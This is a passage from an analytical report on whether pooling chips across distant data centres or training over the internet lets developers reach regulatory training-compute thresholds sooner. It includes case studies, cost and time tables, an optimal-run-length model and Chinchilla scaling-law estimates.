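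Meta has published more detail than either. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several. Each building processed its own share of the data, and only about 11% of the network traffic crossed between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages took at least 85 microseconds between buildings, compared with 40 inside one. Light travels about 9 km through fibre in the extra 45 microseconds, so the buildings may be close enough for Epoch AI to count them as a single data centre.

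The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. That comes to at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Li and colleagues write only "Llama 4", but Behemoth is the obvious candidate for a run on 100,000 GPUs.

Meta now wants to use millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 km apart. To prepare, its engineers built a test system with up to 500 km of coiled fibre between clusters. They found that the arrangement they had used for Llama 4 was not always best over slower links, especially for mixture-of-experts models with many sub-networks.

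Nvidia has tested a much longer connection. In 2025 it reported training Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, across data centres about 1,000 km apart at 96% of the efficiency of a single site. The 4% loss is close to the 5% Epoch AI allowed for in its plan for 23 sites. However, Nvidia was measuring training speed and did not train a complete model this way.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the company's AI network could carry up to 400 Tbps and let a customer train one model across several regions. There seems to be no public account of a particular frontier model trained across Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

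No model trained across distant sites has a public compute estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues give Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as their example of training at a single location. Companies may well have done larger multi-site runs since, and suppliers are preparing for more. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join AI clusters across regions.

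### Runs over the internet

The start-ups Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research did most of the early work on training models over the internet. Two groups connected with Bittensor then trained larger models. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for contributing computing power.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants | Duration | Quality |
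|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in total | About 6 weeks | A little below Llama 2 7B |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants only | – | Below INTELLECT-1 |
| Open run (Pluralis) | 7.5 billion | – | – | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | – | – |
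| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 17 at a time, with 8 B200s each | 3 to 6 months | Similar to Llama 2 70B |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | 2 days | Too little training to compare |

*Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Dashes mark unavailable figures.*

The quality comparisons come mostly from Lidin and colleagues, who tested several of these models on the same seven benchmarks. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than Meta's Llama 2 7B on all seven, usually by only a few points. Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, 40% more than INTELLECT-1, so a small gap is unsurprising.

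Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on every benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, it scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. The tested version came from the project's first run, and the results do not show whether the training method, the data or something else caused the low scores.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which took nearly twice the compute to train. It scored lower than Llama on two tests of common sense (80.6% to 84.3%, and 75.9% to 80.4%). But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B probably benefited from newer data and methods. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

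Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, so its developers needed a way to reject bad or fake work. Their software checked a sample of the updates to see whether each one reduced the model's error on a small batch of text. It also checked whether the update helped more with the text assigned to the participant who submitted it than with other text. If it didn't, the participant got a negative score, because they might have copied someone else's work. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the software used the work of 17. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

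Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing about 94% of the time. INTELLECT-1's participants were computing 82% of the time, even though their model was a seventh of the size. At Covenant-72B's pace, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 80 days without interruptions. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and Covenant AI announced the finished model in March 2026.

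Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training it after 1.1 billion tokens to save money. They meant it to show that a model can be split by layers among single GPUs connected over the internet. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training went about 65% as fast as it would have on the same chips in one place. That figure seems to leave out the pauses for combining copies of the model, which took 18% of the time. Including them would lower the pooling efficiency to about 53%.

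Cruz also argues that the method is cheaper. One copy of Orion's model ran on 16 A100s for about $20 an hour, while a Covenant participant needed eight B200s at about $50 an hour. The lower hourly cost makes Orion easier to join, but a B200 has about seven times the peak speed of an A100, so Orion's chips cost over 40% more per unit of peak speed.

Some other large parameter counts come from tests or plans rather than finished models. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B Decentralized AI Training* describes a test of training software with a 107-billion-parameter model, which did not produce a finished model. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported plans for a much larger run on the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. The Covenant-72B team had left by then.

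That part of the network instead held a 70-day contest from June to August 2026 to improve an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Competitors trained the current best version further on their own hardware, and a new version replaced it only if its error was clearly lower. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 succeeded. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an average score of 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

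Competitors in this contest worked on rival versions, and the losers' work did not enter the final model, so the contest did not pool chips in the usual sense. It has no published compute total. A planned successor has 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting version with random parameters that has not yet been trained.

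Prime Intellect has also done RL over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated answers used to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. In later tests, the trained model appeared worse than the original, though Kryś and colleagues caution that this may have had nothing to do with training over the internet. The company then trained its larger INTELLECT-3 at a single site.

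Of the internet runs in the table with a known total, only Consilience and Covenant-72B exceeded the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. None reached the treaty draft's 10^24 or the EU AI Act's 10^25.

### Could internet runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. But their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculated that it would close around mid-2031.

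The runs since then have fallen below the trend. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out roughly 15 months later, so compute grew about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Growth of twentyfold a year from INTELLECT-1 would have produced a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and no such run is publicly known. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and one well-funded project could narrow the gap, but there is little sign of that at the moment.

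The gap in computing speed may also have been larger than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B achieved 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s, about 300 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could achieve. The batch sizes and timings in Lidin and colleagues' paper imply only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, over 4,000 times less than Atlanta.

Those timings also allow an estimate of how many participants a larger run would need. The estimates below assume that each participant rents eight B200s at Cruz's price of $50 an hour and trains at the speed of Covenant-72B's participants for nine months. They also assume that adding participants does not slow the others down.

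| Training compute | Participants needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 11 | $3.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 110 | $35 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,100 | $350 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5,300 | $1.7 billion |
| 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP (frontier in mid-2031 on Epoch AI's trend) | 37 million | $12 trillion |

The last row is unrealistic, even allowing for cheaper chips by 2031. Its compute is also about 250 times what Colossus 2, the largest data centre today, could supply in nine months. The frontier may well fall below its trend before then, so the date when the two lines cross is a poor guide to what will happen.

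The lower thresholds look much more attainable. The 17 or so participants in Covenant-72B could have reached 10^24 FLOP in about six months. A 10^25 run would need more than six times as many participants. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading start-ups in this field had raised $145 million by mid-2025. The 10^25 run would cost about a quarter of that total, and a 10^26 run would cost more than twice as much as the total. With that many copies, the models would probably also be worse than ones trained at a single site with the same compute.

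Internet training also has to compete with using one cluster. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated computing time for the run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The plan is to use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months on 11 racks of 72 chips each, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

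That is nearly six times the compute of Covenant-72B. At Cruz's price per chip, it would cost about $11 million, while the same number of operations would cost internet participants about $9 million. Since the costs are similar, the main difficulty for internet projects may be recruitment. Marin needed one donor with 792 chips, whereas an internet run has to attract many owners of expensive hardware and keep them for months.

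Volunteers might supply some of the computing power. Pluralis attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, and Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The figure for model training would probably be lower, because protein simulations are far easier to split into independent pieces.

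A network could attract more hardware by paying its participants. Epoch AI values the equipment behind the cryptocurrency Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI models, so this is only a guide to how much hardware payment can attract. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

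## How much sooner would pooled chips reach a threshold?

Pooling would let the largest American companies reach 10^26 FLOP a day or two sooner. Europe has fewer chips, spread over many smaller sites, and pooling them could cut the training time from nearly eight months to one. Setting up the pool could take up much of the time saved.

### The formula with several sites

The time formula for one site was T = C / (n × p × u). When k equal sites train one model with pooling efficiency e, it becomes:

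T = C / (k × n × p × u × e)

Pooling therefore divides the training time by k × e. Two sites at e = 0.95 are 1.9 times as fast as one, and ten sites at e = 0.8 are eight times as fast. If k × e is less than 1, the pool is slower than a single site.

Real sites are seldom equal in capacity. A developer without a pool would use its largest site, so k should be the total capacity divided by that site's capacity. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, the largest site has 779 megawatts, which makes k about 13. That site alone would take about three and a half years to complete the run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, while the whole network could finish it in about 105 days.

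Pooling efficiency combines two kinds of loss, and only one delays reaching a legal threshold. Waiting for the network causes a delay because idle chips perform no operations. Low-communication methods can also produce a slightly worse model, but the extra operations needed to make up for that count towards the threshold. Suppose ten sites have a pooling efficiency of e = 0.8 and never wait for the network. They would pass 10^26 FLOP in a tenth of the time one site needs, but would take an eighth of one site's time to produce an equally good model.

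The times below again assume 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation.

### A company with two large sites

Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites are one example. The Atlanta site has about 769,000 H100-equivalents, and the Wisconsin site had about 450,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The table uses an assumed e of 0.95, close to the 96% that Nvidia reported over a similar distance.

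| Training compute | Atlanta alone | Both sites | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.8 days | 2.5 days | 1.3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 38 days | 25 days | 13 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 380 days | 250 days | 130 days |

Pooling makes little practical difference until the last row, a run of 10^28 FLOP. That run would take over a year in Atlanta alone, which is longer than developers consider worthwhile, but about eight months using both sites. Once Wisconsin has grown to its projected 890,000, the two sites together could finish the run in about 180 days, compared with 325 days in Wisconsin alone.

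### Europe

In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examined whether training across several sites could help Europe develop frontier models. They drew on published research, talks with experts and their own estimates of chips and power. They estimated that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States.

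With all confirmed and likely projects included, the forecast for 2030 is about 3.2 million chips in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States. The American lead would shrink from 11 times Europe's total to 6 times, but the gap would grow from 1.3 million chips to 16 million.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele name a shortage of capital as the chief reason for Europe's lag. They then look at three more specific bottlenecks, and find that pooling substantially eases two of them:

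- **Power.** Utilities are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one site of several gigawatts. Developers can also apply for grid connections in several countries at once. And if sites can reduce their demand when the grid is busy, that frees some capacity.
- **Politics.** More countries get to host a data centre and share the benefits, and non-EU countries can join more easily. An existing EU body that runs shared supercomputers, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, could provide part of the organisation.
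- **Chips.** Pooling adds none. It only allows chips in clusters that are too small for frontier training to work together.

Suppose the 123,000 H100-equivalents were split equally among ten sites, with 12,300 at each and an efficiency of e = 0.8. The quality penalty that Charles and colleagues measured with eight copies of a small model implies about this efficiency.

| Training compute | One site | All ten sites |
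|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 235 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.4 years | 294 days |

The result does not depend much on the exact efficiency. At e = 0.5, the ten sites would still reach 10^26 in 47 days.

The assumption that sites are equal in size matters more. Of the 101 publicly known projects in Europe that AI World tracks, the ten largest make up more than half of planned capacity. A site on Epoch AI's list, at Sines in Portugal, had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. It could reach 10^26 alone in about 90 days, so pooling would save two months instead of seven. Epoch AI expects Sines to have 470,000 by September 2027, enough to reach 10^26 in about six days. But Microsoft is the site's listed user, so a European developer could not count on getting access.

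The EU also plans to build sites of its own. Sieker (2025) describes 19 "AI Factories" for start-ups and researchers, with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. A full-size AI Factory would take 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and all 19 together would take about eight days at e = 0.8. Pooling the gigafactories would start to matter at 10^27 FLOP, where it would cut the time from 290 days to 72.

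### Volunteers with consumer GPUs

A volunteer with a single gaming GPU cannot reach any of these thresholds alone. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's peak speed, so it would take nearly 5,000 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

The table shows what networks of such cards could do if each card were switched on half the time and slow connections halved its speed. These are guesses, and they don't account for the model's quality.

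| Number of GPUs | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 (as in Pluralis's run) | 1.1 years | 11 years | 112 years |
| 100,000 | 7 days | 69 days | 1.9 years |
| 280,000 (Folding@home's peak) | 2.5 days | 25 days | 248 days |

The last row is probably optimistic because many volunteers have slower cards than the RTX 4090. Epoch AI's estimate for a network as fast as Folding@home implies that reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 50 days.

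Memory is also a problem. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for at most 2 billion parameters at 12 bytes each. Each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model would therefore need at least 50 cards exchanging data over home connections, and 280,000 cards would hold up to 5,600 copies to combine. By Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, training with that many copies could take about five times the compute needed to train an equally good model at a single site. A volunteer network could therefore pass 10^25 FLOP and still have a model no better than one trained at a single site with about a fifth of that compute.

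### All the AI chips in the world

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six.

There seems to be no published total for late 2026, so this is a rough projection. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million arrived that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that held in 2026, sales that year would add about 33 million, for a total of 53 million. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 40 million would be running now.

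Data on individual sites give a similar figure. The 96 data centres that Epoch AI tracks can supply 15.1 gigawatts to their computing equipment. At roughly a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, they hold about 15 million H100-equivalents. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI compute. That share suggests a world total of about 34 million.

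If 40 million H100-equivalents trained one model at e = 0.5, they would perform 7 × 10^26 FLOP a day. They would reach 10^27 FLOP in a day and a half, 10^28 in two weeks and 10^29 in about five months. In nine months they could do about 14 times as much as Colossus 2.

The formula also gives three and a half hours for 10^26, but that is impossible with ordinary training. A signal takes about 0.2 seconds to travel through fibre to the other side of the world and back. With one exchange per step, signal delay alone would take 13 hours over a run of 235,000 steps. The critical batch size limits how far a developer can reduce the number of steps. Even if a run of three and a half hours were possible, it would finish less than two days sooner than a run on Colossus 2.

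Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the EU's share at 5%, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same figure for Europe. The table applies these shares to the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, with e = 0.8.

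| Region | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.5 million | 8 hours | 3 days |
| China | 1.6 million | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| EU | 0.8 million | 4.5 days | 45 days |

The EU figure is more than six times RAND's count for Europe. RAND's American total of 1.4 million is also low, since it is less than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. RAND may have counted only chips at identifiable sites, and such counts miss many others. The cluster dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity. The two sets of figures should not be mixed, but both put Europe far behind the United States, by a factor of 11 in one set and about 14 in the other.

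In theory, China could gain more from pooling than the United States could. The largest Chinese site on Epoch AI's June list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, has about 130,000 H100-equivalents and would need 223 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. A national pool could do it in 23 days, but it would have to combine chips from rival companies and make Nvidia and Huawei hardware work together. China's share of the world's AI compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned only about 5% of it at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

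### How many chips are available

All the cases so far assume that the chips have nothing else to do. Most of them are busy.

OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its compute that year went to serving users and half to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, less than a quarter of the total, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents, was available for final runs.

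That is only slightly more than the 370,000 at Fairwater Atlanta at the time. OpenAI could in principle have done its final training in Atlanta and its other work elsewhere, with almost no need to pool. Adding the remaining 1.3 million would have sped up training, but only by taking chips away from customers and from the experiments that improve the next model.

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest already runs smaller companies' language models, systems for images and biology, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's chips ran recommender systems in mid-2025.

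Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A pool without any of them could draw on at most 29%, or about 4.6 million of the 16 million then running.

Large data centres have some spare capacity. Their average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity, partly because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. But pretraining needs the same chips for weeks or months, so capacity that is free for a few hours at night is of little use. It could be more useful for generating answers in reinforcement learning, where machines can join and leave during a run.

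A developer that wants someone else's chips therefore usually has to outbid the current users. Prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 alone could reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten days, so a company with that much money doesn't need to pool small sites.

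Sites that are far apart also need fast links unless they use low-communication methods. At Epoch AI's prices, a new cable with the capacity planned for the 23 sites costs about $60,000 per kilometre, so a 3,000 km European ring would cost about $180 million. Permits may be harder to get than funding, because the cable would cross many jurisdictions.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend that the EU first survey its spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre. They also want it to speed up permits and grid connections, approve a list of sites in advance, and clarify how data protection and sovereignty laws apply when training data moves between member states. These recommendations suggest that much of the groundwork for a European pool remains to be done.

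### When set-up time cancels the gain

If one site would need time T₁ for a run, a pool saves time only when its set-up takes less than:

T₁ × (1 − 1 / (k × e))

| Pool | Training compute | Longest set-up that still saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's two sites | 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 days |
| Microsoft's two sites | 10^28 FLOP | 130 days |
| Ten European sites | 10^25 FLOP | 21 days |
| Ten European sites | 10^26 FLOP | 206 days |
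| Ten European sites | 10^27 FLOP | 5.6 years |

There is no good public figure for how long it takes to organise a pool. Microsoft owns both of its sites and has already linked them, so it could presumably start quickly. Ten European operators in different countries would have to agree on who pays, who controls the model and whose other work has to stop. That could easily take more than seven months, after which pooling is no longer useful for reaching 10^26 FLOP. For 10^27 FLOP, the pool would still finish before a single site even after several years of negotiation.

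The first site could start training before the others are ready. If one European site started at once and the other nine joined after six months, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 190 days, compared with 212 days if all ten waited to start together and 235 days if the first site trained alone. Epoch AI thinks developers could add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, and Google has done so in an experiment with Decoupled DiLoCo.

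Most of the set-up also has to be done only once. A pool that takes a year to organise is useless for a single run of 10^26 FLOP, but once organised it could do about a dozen such runs a year.

### Running longer

The simplest alternative to pooling is to run one site for longer. Epoch AI's 100-day plan is about as long as several well-known training runs. In nine months, one site would do 2.7 times as much computation as in 100 days. That matches three sites pooled for 100 days at e = 0.9, without a long-distance network.

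Lengthening a training run stops being worthwhile at some point, because a developer has to choose its chips and training method at the start, and competitors who start later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that the best length is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The logic is easiest to follow by counting back from a fixed release date. A run of length T years performs operations in proportion to T, but it has to start T years before the release, with the chips and methods of that time. If progress in both multiplies results by G each year, the run is worth:

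T / G^T

This is largest when T = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and the same money buys 1.35 times as much computing power. G is therefore 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
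| 24 months | 46% |

The peak is quite flat, so a run of six months or a year would lose only about 6%. The best length depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If efficiency doubles each year, the best length is about 12 months, and if it grows sixfold each year, the best length is under six months. The model assumes smooth progress and leaves out improvements to the method during the run, which would favor longer runs.

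The nine-month limit applies to training a good model. For a developer who only wants to cross a legal threshold, the best length for a training run becomes 3.3 years, because better algorithms do not add FLOP and only the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware counts. But hardly anyone would train an outdated model for three years just to pass 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI forecasts that frontier runs will reach this limit in 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would need more chips to keep compute growing as fast.

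### Waiting, building or renting

Pooling two sites at e = 0.95 immediately gives a developer 1.9 times the speed of one. If performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, the developer would have to wait more than two years for better chips to match that on the same budget.

Building a larger site also takes time, from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The table compares the options for the European example, assuming six months to set up the pool and two years to build a single site for 123,000 H100s.

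| Option | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rent 123,000 H100s at one site | 24 days | 235 days |
| Pool ten sites, after a six-month set-up | 212 days | 1.3 years |
| Use one existing site | 235 days | 6.4 years |
| Build one large site | 2.1 years | 2.6 years |

Renting is by far the fastest option if a provider has a large enough cluster free, and it is also cheaper per operation. At October 2026 prices, 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million at one site. At e = 0.8, the pool needs a quarter more chip time to train an equally good model, so the cost rises to about $240 million. But most clusters of that size are in the United States, and a government that wants its own frontier model may not want to depend on them.

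Pooling would reach 10^26 only slightly sooner than using one existing site, and building a new site would take by far the longest. Pooling would reach 10^27 sooner than a new site if setting up the pool takes less than about 22 months, though the new site would be less restricted in its training methods.

A pool may also be the quickest way to bring *new* chips into use where the grid cannot supply one large site, because ten smaller sites can apply for power at the same time. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele emphasise this gain for Europe, but the formula leaves it out because it takes the number of chips as given.

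### Who gains

The nine-month limit lets us identify which developers could pass a threshold only by pooling. The table shows the most training compute that one site, or ten equal sites at e = 0.8, could provide in nine months.

| H100-equivalents per site | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
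| 100,000 | 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

Ten sites with between about 1,400 and 11,000 H100-equivalents each could reach 10^26 FLOP within nine months only by pooling. Smaller sites would be too slow even when pooled, and larger ones could each reach the threshold in time alone. For 10^25 FLOP, the range is about 140 to 1,100 per site, which is within reach of a group of universities or start-ups if they can keep all their chips free for the nine months.

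Sites just above the range, like the 12,300-chip ones in the European example, could reach 10^26 FLOP up to seven months sooner if the pool already exists, but could save little or no time if their operators have to organise it first. The companies with the largest data centres would save at most a few days on either legal threshold. Pooling could save them months only on runs of around 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in the state laws.

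## Does more training compute make a model more capable?

For a fixed training method, more compute reliably lowers a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text. A model with lower loss is usually more capable, but how much more is hard to predict. Since 2024, developers have also made models much more capable through reinforcement learning (RL), which hardly changes the loss.

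### Scaling laws

Researchers measure loss by giving a model text it has never seen and checking the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A token the model gave a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance has a loss of 4.61.

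Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. Each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%, and some of the curves held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on just 300 billion tokens.

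Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, more than ten times what GPT-3 had used.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model, Gopher, but was trained on more than four times as much text. Training each model took about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Gopher scored 60%.

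Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. Both shrink as the model and its training text grow, but neither reaches zero.

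This formula is the main theoretical support for compute thresholds. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so once a developer has chosen a sensible ratio of data to parameters, compute alone determines the predicted loss. A regulator can use this one number, known before training starts, as a rough guide to how good the model will be. But predicted loss falls smoothly as compute increases, so the formula gives no reason to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in particular.

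### What ten times the compute buys

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP would train a model with 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 1.85. A run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model with 913 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.80.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
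|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.01 | 13.4% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 14.7% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.77 | 17.0% |

*The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, calculated from the loss.*

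Each tenfold increase in compute removes a little under a third of the loss that training can still remove, so each gain is smaller than the last. Ten pooled sites, each with 10,000 H100-equivalents, could do about eight times as much training in nine months as one site alone. By this formula, the extra compute would lower the loss by about 0.03.

As the curve flattens, small drops in quality also take proportionally more compute to make up. In experiments by Charles and colleagues, a 10-billion-parameter model trained as four separate copies had a 0.3% higher loss than with normal training, which about 6% more compute would have made up. At 10^25 FLOP, making up 0.3% would take about 27% more compute by Hoffmann's formula, though the increase in loss may be smaller in a model of that size.

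Developers often depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The formula predicts a loss of 1.95. With the same compute, Meta could have trained a 77-billion-parameter model with a predicted loss of 1.93, but that model would have been almost ten times as expensive to run.

Other researchers have since corrected the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's charts for *Chinchilla Scaling*, and found that the published numbers fit it poorly. Their version is:

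L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

It still supports a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, but it predicts that increasing training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.03 (from 1.91 to 1.88) instead of 0.05.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) explained the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 studies in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The 2020 study left out the compute used by the model's last layer, and its training settings put small models at a disadvantage. That made larger models look like a better use of compute than they were.

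Both versions of the formula are based on models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, so the figures for 10^26 FLOP extrapolate to more than 100 times the compute of any of those models. The figures also apply to only one training method and one kind of text. A developer with better data or a better architecture would have a different curve.

### From loss to abilities

Loss tracks training compute much more closely than it tracks the abilities people want from a language model, such as writing working software or answering medical questions.

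A model's loss is an average over every token. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy words and punctuation, while the ability to solve a physics problem may depend on a few tokens in a million. A model could therefore become much better at physics with almost no change in its loss.

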